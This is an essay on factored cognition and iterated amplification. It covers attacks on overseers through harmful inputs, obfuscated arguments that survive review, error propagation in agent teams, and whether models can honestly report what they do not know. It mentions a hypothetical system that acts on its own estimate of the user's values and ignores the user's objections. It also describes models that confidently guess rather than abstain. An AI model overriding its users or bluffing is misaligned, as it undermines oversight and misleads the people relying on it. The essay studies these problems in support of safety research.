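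His plan assumes that harmful inputs have to be fairly complex, and that workers can break any question into pieces simpler than the simplest harmful input. If so, no worker sees a piece complex enough to do harm, and attacking the group takes a more complex input than attacking one person. A group made up of such groups should be harder still to attack, and after enough rounds a successful attack might be too complex for anybody to construct.

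To make this precise, Christiano imagined a person choosing questions at random by a mixture of methods. If question Q comes up with probability µ(Q), its complexity is −log µ(Q), so rarer questions are more complex. Half of the time, the person chooses a question, imagines answering it, and picks one of the subquestions that arise. If each question leads to N subquestions, the probability of a particular subquestion S is at least

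µ(S) ≥ (total probability of all questions that lead to S) / 2N

The subquestion is therefore simpler than the question it came from, as long as that question accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32. "When did this happen?" easily meets the condition because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or thousands of other things. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

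The plan also needs the simplest questions to be safe, and people could test whether they are. Christiano calculated that ten people could produce about two million questions a year, and that they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often by aiming for dangerous questions as by choosing at random. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. A binary tree with 99 rounds of splitting has about 10³⁰ nodes. The comparison is loose because the tree's questions wouldn't be random, but even an extremely rare kind of harmful question could turn up in a tree that large.

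Splitting tasks into small pieces can also make the system lose some of its abilities. A translator who knows French can translate a sentence by reading it, but may not be able to explain how. If nobody is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano expected that after enough rounds, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend looking things up in a dictionary. He proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway, and hoped that the remaining abilities would be enough to acquire the rest from outside sources.

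The condition on complexity creates a more awkward problem for anyone checking the tree. It requires that a worker can't guess from a subquestion what it is for. Workers who don't know what a question is for are more likely to cause mix-ups like the one over "the iceberg", so protecting against attacks may cause more accidental faults between nodes.

### Reading a sentence without seeing it

*Meta-execution* was Christiano's proposal for splitting up even the reading of an input. Workers exchange messages made of text and pointers, which stand for other messages or for copies of the worker. A worker sees only a few messages at a time. It can look at another part of the input by following a pointer, start a new copy, ask a copy a question, or send back an answer.

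Suppose a worker fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. An input contains the sentence "Ana is not playing solitaire", but the worker receives something like "a sentence with the list of words [x]" instead. One copy looks at the word "playing" and another at "solitaire", and each can answer questions about its word. The worker gradually works out that the sentence claims person [a] lacks property [b], where [b] points to "currently doing activity [c]", so the system understands the sentence without any copy reading it.

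The phrase might still come up by accident when a worker describes what the sentence means. Christiano suggested having workers vary their wording at random, so an attacker couldn't force a particular unusual phrase to appear. The attacker would have to create a situation in which workers were likely to produce it, which seems much harder.

Misleading arguments are harder, because someone eventually has to judge them. Workers could break up the judgement too, by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], then reviewing the list of steps that convinced them. But people might accept a wrong argument, then a description of how they came to accept it, then a description of that, and so on. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example, and thought that an argument that passed every review might simply be a good one.

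The obfuscated arguments that Christiano and Barnes reported in 2020 are close to an example, since a review of people's judgments on each step would find them sensible. They differ from what Christiano had in mind because no single step is unusually persuasive, and the damage comes from accepting a very large number of ordinary steps.

Christiano later wrote in a note added to his 2016 proposal that he still considered the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He didn't explain why, though one obvious difficulty is that people have skills, such as translation, that they can't break into parts. The idea has had little attention since. A reader who later searched the forum LessWrong for discussion of security amplification or meta-execution found one passing reference in three years.

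Splitting tasks may also introduce new flaws. In an exchange with Christiano, a commenter compared meta-execution to programming, in which a person has to break a task into parts and can make mistakes in doing so. Security amplification was meant to remove weaknesses that workers inherit from people, but a badly designed split adds a new weakness, which can cause harm even without an attacker.

Christiano gave an example of the other way a well-behaved group can go wrong. A worker asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. The worker then asks, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions are sensible, and the helpers may answer them as well as they can. But the system is now acting on its own estimate of what the user wants, when it was supposed to help the user and stay under the user's control. If the estimate is slightly wrong,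 the best behaviour according to it might include ignoring the user's objections.

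## What experiments with language models show

A distilled model keeps a tree's answers but not the tree. Suppose one of its training examples came from the million helpers who searched for a factor and found none. The model wrongly learns that the number is prime. If a user asks for reasons, the model may well give some, but the million reports that led to the mistake are no longer available.

### A mistake over several rounds of training

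Mistakes can also multiply from one round to the next. As a rough illustration, suppose that every amplified answer depends on five subanswers, that all five must be right, and that the first model gets 0.1% of questions wrong. The next three models then get about 0.5%, 2.5% and 12% wrong, and two more rounds would bring the error rate to about 96%.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that the person who splits and recombines the questions never makes a mistake or catches one, and that each new model copies the amplified system's answers exactly. It also assumes that the subquestions are as hard for the model as the questions it has just learned to answer. Subquestions should be easier, and many nodes still answer correctly when a subanswer is wrong, so errors would usually grow more slowly than calculated, although imperfect copying could make them grow faster.

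If the amplified system makes a random error on one question in 1,000, a model trained to copy it may learn the general rule from the other 999 and end up more accurate than its training data. If the system makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, the model can learn the mistake as part of the rule, and a better learner copies it more exactly. A model might also memorise a random error. Every copy of the model then repeats it, so a vote among the copies can't remove it, even if a vote before training would have.

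The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues show errors entering at each level and how training can control them. One of their five toy problems is equivalent to tracking a card through repeated shuffles. Each shuffle moves 64 cards to new positions by the same fixed rule, and the task is to find where a card ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find where it is after 40, the hand-coded program splits the question into where it is after 20 and where a card starting from that position would be after another 20. Only the result of a single shuffle can be looked up directly, and the lookup is always right.

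At each level, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was at the level below, because each of its answers depended on several of the model's answers being right. The model was in turn less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. Even so, it learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the hand-coded program per task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

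The errors didn't keep growing, probably because the model kept training on the easy questions. Its answers about two or three shuffles soon became almost perfect, so the answers to harder questions could build on better ones. Some decompositions also included checks. To find the first step on the shortest path through a network, the program could compare two candidates and keep the one closer to the destination. When subanswers were inconsistent, the program returned a question mark.

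Hidden faults were unlikely in these tasks. The designers knew that every split was sound, that the answers to the leaf questions were certain, and that a program could compute the right result. The experiments are good evidence that errors can stay small over several levels if the leaf answers are reliable. They provide little evidence about what happens when copies of the model share a false belief about a leaf question.

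### Errors in long texts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a tree to summarise whole books, mostly novels, a task that is much harder to judge. The summaries came from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. A fixed procedure cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book, usually three levels above the passages. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to provide some context.

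To test the system, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from one to seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a six and over 15% got a five, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating at each level.

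Their training method did nothing to stop such errors from passing upward. Raters of individual steps compared each summary only with the text the model was given, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of a wrong summary could therefore receive the highest rating. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original book might have helped, but the models could read only short texts, and the change would have made the raters' job harder.

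In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only the same passage might easily have accepted this. But a reader who doubts the proposal can trace it down through the levels of summaries to the original passage by reading about 30 short texts.

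Omissions are harder to trace. Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical book in which love or resentment builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Every summary could then be good for its length while the last one missed a main theme of the book, and a reader might have to read most of the book to notice. This comes close to an obfuscated decomposition, and it resembles the film reviews in which Ought found evidence spread too thinly to quote. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often such omissions happened.

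Training on the whole tree was also difficult. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary above them did about as well as one trained on every level. This may be because each round of training changed the model's summaries, so its input at the higher levels kept differing from the text it had trained on. Wu and colleagues didn't try distillation, so people could still read the tree behind each summary.

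A later framework separates the sources of error in such trees. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, distinguish three. *Task noise* is what the split itself loses, even if every worker is perfect. *Model noise* comes from the workers' mistakes, and *aggregator noise* from mistakes in combining their answers. Each stage keeps some fraction of the score that was still achievable, and the fractions multiply:

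overall score kept = (kept by the split) × (kept by the aggregator) × (kept by the workers)

If each stage keeps 90%, the whole system keeps 73%.

One of the tasks shows how splitting a question can lose the answer even when every worker is right. Suppose the question is to find the second-smallest number in the list 3, 8, 9, 4, 7, 10, and two workers each get half of the list. If each reports the second-smallest number in their half, they correctly answer 8 and 7, but the worker above them can't get the right answer, 4, from those numbers. If each reports their two smallest numbers, the worker above sees 3, 8, 4 and 7 and can pick out the 4. In the experiments, a planner model wrote the workers' instructions and made this kind of correction itself.

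Xu and colleagues tried six tasks on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, using models from 2024. Most models got worse as texts got longer, so a weaker model given the text in pieces could beat GPT-4o given all of it at once. On five of the tasks, splitting the text did about as well as the best single model or better. It did badly on the sixth, working out the name of a hidden character from a script, because the clues were scattered across the text.

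The planner could check its instructions against examples with known answers and revise them. Known answers also made it easy to choose how long the pieces should be, since testing each length on just five documents was usually enough to find one nearly as good as the best. A bad split is therefore easy to discover with a few right answers to compare against, but people who need a tree because they can't judge the answer don't have that help. The three kinds of noise also describe only how much of the score a system loses, not whether its wrong answers looked right.

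### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Reading a tree helps an inspector only if the final answer came from the steps. Language models can write out their reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting a question makes this less common in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They used an Anthropic model from the Claude 1.3 generation and 1,200 multiple-choice questions with known answers.

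The model answered questions in three ways. In the first, *chain of thought*, it reasoned step by step before answering. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in the same context. In the third, *factored decomposition*, it answered each subquestion in a separate context that did not include the original question. To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it would write subquestions about when each band formed, get 1996 and 2004, and conclude "yes".

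The researchers then tampered with the process. In one test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step and continue from there. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
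| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the answers depend more on the written steps and less on the user's hint. They also lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought, though it stayed above the 79.7% the model scored with worked examples but no written reasoning. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. When one of these went unanswered, the model sometimes repeated it in the same form and again got no answer.

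If answers depend on the steps, the record is more useful to someone checking a tree to find out why an answer is wrong, but a wrong step is also more likely to make the answer wrong. The researchers knew which step contained each planted mistake, so nobody in the experiment had to look for them. In an obfuscated decomposition, even a completely faithful record would be a long list of steps that all look sound.

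Newer systems let models start their own subtasks. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a similar arrangement, with special markers for starting a subtask and returning its result. A worker in HCH similarly receives answers without the work behind them. Unlike distillation, these systems produce a sequence of calls that the operator can save and read.

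*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce earlier results with recursive models, in which deeper recursion lowered accuracy. Some subtasks led the model to supply physical constants from memory when it should have searched the text it was given. In one run, DeepSeek v3.2 spent over 12 minutes deriving and rechecking answers it already had, then failed to produce the output in the required form. Because these faults were easy to see, they are better evidence about how well current models manage recursion than about hidden errors.

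### How teams of agents pass on errors

Most current systems that divide up work do so among *agents*, models that can use tools and take several actions in a row. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks with known answers or clear tests of success. It used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget.

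In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system simply joined their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task as equals. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and discussion between members.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Failure rate compared with one agent | Kim and colleagues' measure of error amplification |
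|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the length of the agents' transcripts. The figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes. The third column, which is derived from the average success rates, shows much smaller differences. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the amplification measure had no significant effect on success by itself once they accounted for other features of the teams.

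The type of task mattered more. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of the tasks and single agents 34.9%, since different agents could look into company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents solved 56.8%, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%. For example, one agent can make a diorite wall in three quick steps. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was needed. Anyone who knows the game can see at once that this is a bad decomposition.

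A coordinator was good at catching some errors. The rate of failures to use already established information was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones, and contradictions were also less common in centralised teams. Comparing the agents' reports tends to reveal both kinds of error. A coordinator is less likely to notice a mistake on which all the reports agree.

Agreement can also come from a single source. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many other agents adopted it. The more often an agent heard the error from others, the more likely it was to accept it. If each mention has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three mentions have a 66% chance, even if all three come from the same planted sentence. The experimenters knew the error and could follow it from agent to agent, which someone inspecting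 an ordinary tree couldn't do.

### Faults that nobody looked for

A fault can survive simply because no worker treats finding it as part of their job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager model divide a programming job among eight coding agents, all copies of the same Claude model, and compared the result with what one agent produced alone. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

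One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at 4,000 dollars each, and discharging the other 73 patients at 500 dollars each would bring the average to 1,445 dollars. The agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

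Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably widen or narrow the gap between teams and single agents.

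Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis job. Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and look for an explanation. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, only about 4 points of the difference remained.

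This suggests that the teams did worse mainly because nobody took responsibility for the whole, but the evidence is correlational. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its judgments with quotations. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, because these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

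Unlike obfuscated flaws, these faults would have shown up in a single run on labelled data. But they arose much as flaws in a decomposition tree might, because each coder could do a reasonable job on one module and the whole program could still miss patients. Having other agents review each module didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. The responsible agent had an overall view of the program, which workers in factored cognition don't have. This remedy works when one agent can run and understand the program, but if a decomposition tree is too large for any worker to understand, there is no obvious choice of agent for this role.

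Managers also skip easy checks. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) planted plausible but wrong transcripts next to the images and recordings they were supposed to describe. Managers often relied on the transcript instead of asking a helper that can see or hear to check the original. One manager accepted a wrong humidity reading this way. The transcript looked sound by itself, so this case meets part of the definition of an obfuscated decomposition, but one request to a helper would have exposed the error.

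Useful information can also be lost between a helper and the model coordinating it. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a coordinating model asks a helper to get figures on economic growth from the World Bank's website. The site doesn't allow automated visitors, but the helper doesn't report this, and the coordinator keeps sending requests that fail for the same reason. Instructing helpers to report such failures brought only limited gains. A coordinator can also reject a correct answer. In one case, a helper correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the coordinator had the year as 2022 and rejected the answer.

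### No direct test so far

None of these experiments tests obfuscated decompositions directly. The main ones differ in who chose the decomposition, whether the researchers knew the right answers, and how hard the faults were to find.

| Experiment | Who chose the split | Were right answers known? | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, toy problems | The designers | Yes | Arose in training; easy to check |
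| Wu and colleagues, book summaries | A fixed procedure | No single right answer, but the final raters had read the books | Arose naturally; false statements traceable, omissions harder |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues, separate contexts | The model, after seeing examples | Yes | Some natural, some planted at known steps |
| Xu and colleagues, long texts | A planner model, or people in some comparisons | Yes | Arose naturally; visible in the scores |
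| Kim and colleagues, agent teams | A coordinating model in some teams, within a structure the researchers set | Yes | Arose naturally; sorted by type |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, programming teams | A manager model | Yes, from labelled test data | Arose naturally; one test run would reveal them |
| *ClawArena-Team*, misleading transcripts | A manager model | Yes | Planted; one look at the original would reveal them |

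A direct test would need trees that give wrong answers through steps that inspectors have already accepted, mixed with sound trees of similar size and wording. Researchers could then measure how much of a tree inspectors have to unpack before they find the fault, and whether that amount grows in proportion to the tree's size. Existing benchmarks could supply the wrong trees, since researchers know which final answers are wrong. But questions with readily available reference answers may need only small trees, where a fault would be hard to hide.

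Even the more basic question of which tasks can usefully be split "remains open", according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). The faults that are hardest to find are the least likely to appear in experimental results, so it is not very reassuring that most of the faults found so far were easy to find once somebody looked.

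## Whether workers can report what they do not know

Many of these faults seem simple to remedy. Workers in a cooperative tree gain nothing by bluffing, so one who doesn't know an answer could say "I don't know" (an *abstention*) or give a probability instead of a plain yes or no.

Having workers report what they do not know works only if they can tell when they are ignorant and are willing to say so. Their doubts must also reach the top of the tree with their meaning intact. The tree must still answer questions, because one whose workers always abstain is useless even though it never misleads anyone.

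### Guessing without a motive

A model can learn to bluff even if it has no goals. In the training loop, the first model learns to imitate a person's answers. If the person knows that a certain bridge opened in 1932, the answer in the training example is "1932". A model with no information about bridges can still learn from such examples to answer questions about opening dates with a confident four-digit number, so it gives a plausible year when asked about another bridge. A model can also learn to answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly, if the person wrote "I don't know" in the training examples.

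Scoring can also teach a model to guess. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 20% sure does better on average by guessing than by abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are probably a major reason language models state falsehoods so confidently.

A penalty for wrong answers helps, but its size matters. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses w points, and an abstention scores zero, a worker that is right with probability p gains p − w(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). With a penalty of one point, it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is far too lax for a leaf of a conjunctive tree. Making workers abstain unless they are 99.9% sure would require a penalty of 999 points.

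AA-Omniscience is itself a test of how readily models guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The company then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

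hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This formula counts only the questions a model failed to get right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and abstained or gave a partly right answer on the rest, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

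For a tree, the share of wrong answers among those a model does give matters more. The published scores allow an estimate of this share for three of the models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, explains that the company's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures for Opus below come from its net score of 48.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
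|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Opus knew more of the answers than Argon, but when it chose to answer, it was wrong about five times as often. A designer choosing workers for a conjunctive tree might well prefer Argon.

These figures don't predict how often leaves would be wrong in a real tree. The test questions are meant to be ones that only an expert in the field could answer, while most leaf questions should be easier, and workers could often look up the answer. But the test is also easier than a tree in one way, because every question is self-contained and has one short, exact answer. It is probably easier to notice that you don't know a number than that you have misunderstood a question.

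The measure also doesn't separate a model that knowingly guesses from one that has a false belief. Some evidence suggests that much of the guessing is a habit. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. The newer model may be better at recognising when it doesn't know, or it may just be more willing to admit it. Firmer instructions or better training could reduce guessing further, but they would do less about sincere mistakes, which may account for many of the wrong answers that even Argon gave.

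### What abstaining costs

A tree can be useless even if its workers abstain exactly when they should. In a strictly conjunctive tree, the top question goes unanswered if any leaf does. If the tree has 500 leaves and the worker at each one abstains 1% of the time, independently of the others, the tree gives an answer with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Cutting the abstention rate to 0.1% raises this to 61%. With a million leaves and an abstention rate of one in a million, the tree would still fail to answer 63% of the time.

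But the worker above can see an abstention, which is a great advantage over a wrong answer. About five of the 500 leaves would abstain, and for just those five, the workers above could ask another copy, split the question differently or look for more information. If a second copy also abstains 1% of the time, independently of the first, both abstain on only one leaf in 10,000, and 95% of trees give an answer. If the copies all lack the same knowledge, though, the second copy will abstain too.

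A tree can also give an answer that depends on something it couldn't find out. If a helper in the holiday example can't find out how long a new passport takes, the worker at the top can still say, "Bali, provided the passport arrives within four weeks." The traveller can use that answer, and could probably manage with five such conditions. A million-leaf tree in which 1% of the leaves abstain would have 10,000 conditions. Somewhere on the way up, a worker with only a few minutes would have to reduce them to a phrase like "some details are uncertain", and nobody above would know which details were uncertain or how much they mattered.

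Robust trees are less affected when workers abstain. Suppose each worker is assigned one line of a network's logs. If 1% of them abstain and the others find that 2% of their lines are suspicious, then at most about 3% of all the lines are suspicious, even if every unread line is. The tree can still establish that the figure is below 5%.

Abstention does not help when the false leaf looks no more doubtful than the true ones, because no confidence threshold can separate it from them. In the large tree of sealed coins, each worker's doubt is about one in a million. A rule that lets workers answer when they are 99.9% sure lets all of them answer, including the one with the false leaf. A rule strict enough to stop that worker stops all the others too, and it would also block a sound tree whose workers had the same small doubt.

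### A million small doubts

Probabilities preserve small doubts that a yes or no would discard, but combining them is difficult. Let a tree have n leaves, exactly one of which is false, with nothing to show which one. Each worker rightly says that its own leaf is true with probability 1 − 1/n. A worker above who treats the leaves as independent multiplies these together and gets

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

The combined probability that all the leaves are true is 32% for four leaves and 35% for ten. As the number of leaves grows, it approaches 1/e, the 37% from the search for a factor. The real probability is zero. No leaf worker made a mistake, and the error came entirely from combining their answers as if they were independent.

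The same reports are also consistent with near certainty that every worker is correct. Suppose a million workers each check one payment against the same bank record, and they can go wrong only if that record is corrupt, which has a one-in-a-million chance. Each worker reports the same tiny doubt as before, but they are now either all correct or all wrong, so the chance of any error is only one in a million.

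| How the million doubts are related | Chance that every leaf is true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one leaf is false | 0% |
| The leaves are independent | 37% |
| All the leaves depend on one shared fact | 99.9999% |

The worker above receives the same numbers in all three cases. In general, the chance that every leaf is true can be as high as the probability of the least certain leaf, and as low as one minus the sum of the leaves' chances of being false (or zero, if that sum is more than one). If each of a hundred leaves has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is at least 99.99%, however the leaves are related. With a million such leaves, it could be anywhere from zero to 99.9999%.

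If workers had to be even more certain, somebody would have to check that their certainty is justified. Showing with 95% confidence that a worker errs less than once in a million questions takes about three million test questions without a mistake. A perfect score on 6,000 questions, the original size of AA-Omniscience, would show at the same confidence level only that the worker errs less than about once in 2,000.

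Training can also discourage workers from reporting small doubts accurately, a problem Barnes and Christiano noticed in their work on debate. If a claim is 98% likely and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%, a judge who picks whichever answer turns out closer to the truth will prefer the exaggeration 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano solved this by scoring debaters on how much probability they gave to the truth.

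One such method scores each worker by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be true. A worker who makes the exaggeration then gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 points when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. Training workers this way requires somebody to find out what is true, which is feasible for practice questions but not for the open questions that people would want a tree to answer.

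Conditional probabilities repair the multiplication. Each worker gives the probability that their leaf is true if all the earlier leaves are true. For a tree with four leaves, exactly one of them false, this gives

3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0

Suppose exactly one of four leaves is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The first leaf then has a three in four chance of being true. If it is true, the second has a two in three chance, and if both are true, the third has a one in two chance. If the first three are all true, the last must be false. Barnes and Christiano adopted a similar rule for debates, so that an honest debater who knows that two claims can't both be true can say "50%" for the first and "0% if the first is true" for the second.

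That debater can see both claims and knows that they conflict, whereas a worker in a tree sees only one. To notice a conflict, the worker would need all the earlier questions and answers, which in a large tree are more than anyone could read, and would have to understand how they bear on the new question. In the search for a factor, the last helper could say "then the factor must be in my range" only if they knew that the number isn't prime. But anyone who knows that can reject the tree's conclusion without asking any of the helpers. The repair works when some worker knows how the answers depend on one another, but the scheme doesn't ensure that any worker does.

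### An overseer that knows what the model knows

Workers also have to decide what counts as knowing. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson one step at a time. If workers abstain whenever they can't give their reasons in steps, the tree loses all of that knowledge.

Suppose a model has learned from thousands of vibration recordings to predict which bridges will soon need repair. It is right 90% of the time, but nobody has been able to describe the pattern it relies on. A tree of workers checks one bridge's recording for known defects, with each worker looking at one part, and finds none. The tree might then report that the bridge is sound, even though the model predicts that it will soon need repair.

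Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* defines *ascription universality*, which is meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Roughly, once we know the system's answer, learning the simpler computation's result shouldn't change our minds. The bridge tree lacks this property, since a sensible engineer who had heard that the bridge was sound would want to inspect it again after seeing the model's prediction.

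Christiano believed that the safety of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH has this property, that is, whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are impossible for people to understand. An overseer who knows everything a model knows will also know about any harmful consequence the model predicts from a plan it recommends. Barnes made a similar argument to Filan, adding that people could also use everything the model knows to pursue their own aims. She thought that getting a model to report everything it knows would be enough to catch deception, but was less sure that it was necessary.

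Even an overseer with universality would not know about anything the model didn't know. Barnes pointed out that such an overseer would not stop a robot from walking off a cliff if the robot didn't know what cliffs were. An overseer without universality has the further problem that "I don't know" can mean either that nobody knows or that the model knows and the decomposition tree cannot access that knowledge. More research might help in the first case, but in the second, somebody is about to ignore a good warning from the model.

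When nobody can explain what a model knows, workers can still ask about its track record. They can answer "How often has this model been right about bridges like this one?" if someone kept the test results. If the model has been right 90% of the time, its warning about a bridge is a good reason to inspect that bridge. But a record from steel bridges is weak evidence about a bridge made of a new material, and the questions people most want to give to a tree are often unlike any with known answers.

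### Writing the intuition down

*Imitative generalisation*, also known as *learning the prior*, is Christiano's proposal for turning such intuitions into something people can use. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* points out that people who train a model to answer questions, the obvious way to get at its knowledge, can supply training answers only for questions they can answer themselves. The model's answers to other questions then depend on how it happens to generalise from these.

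In imitative generalisation, training looks for a set of notes, z, that would help a person make the predictions. In the bridge example, these notes might be a manual for interpreting vibration recordings. Good notes must seem plausible to people and must also lead them to predictions that fit the data:

z* = the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes z before they see the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person using the notes assigns to yᵢ, the right answer to example xᵢ. The sum covers all the examples. A person with the best notes, z*, then answers new questions, and a model learns to imitate the answers.

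Two possible notes about bridges illustrate why plausibility matters. The first is that a bridge whose hum drops in pitch over the winter has loose bolts. People give this a 1% chance of being true, and it fits the repair records 1,000 times as well as having no notes. The second is that bridges with odd serial numbers need repair. People give this a one-in-a-million chance, but by luck it fits the records 5,000 times as well as having no notes. Multiplying plausibility by fit gives 10 for the first note and 0.005 for the second, so the first scores 2,000 times higher, although a search for the best fit alone would have chosen the second.

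If this worked, a tree could use what the model had learned without relying on unexplained predictions. One worker can answer a question such as "Did the pitch drop over the winter?" and another can check the answer.

The idea is still more a research programme than a usable method. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the original proposal as very high-level, with many details left to work out. A set of notes containing everything a large model knows would be much too long for a person to read, so people would need an amplified system to help them judge it. This brings back the problem that the notes were supposed to solve. A tree can't judge the notes one entry at a time, because two entries that are each plausible may contradict each other or be absurd in combination, so its workers might approve every entry even when the notes as a whole are bad.

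### Calibrated and still wrong

Willingness to abstain looks like the easiest condition of honest reporting to achieve, given how much it already varies between models. Recognising ignorance is harder. People usually measure it by *calibration*. A worker is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. This is an average over many questions, while a tree usually concentrates on one subject, so even a very good record can be misleading.

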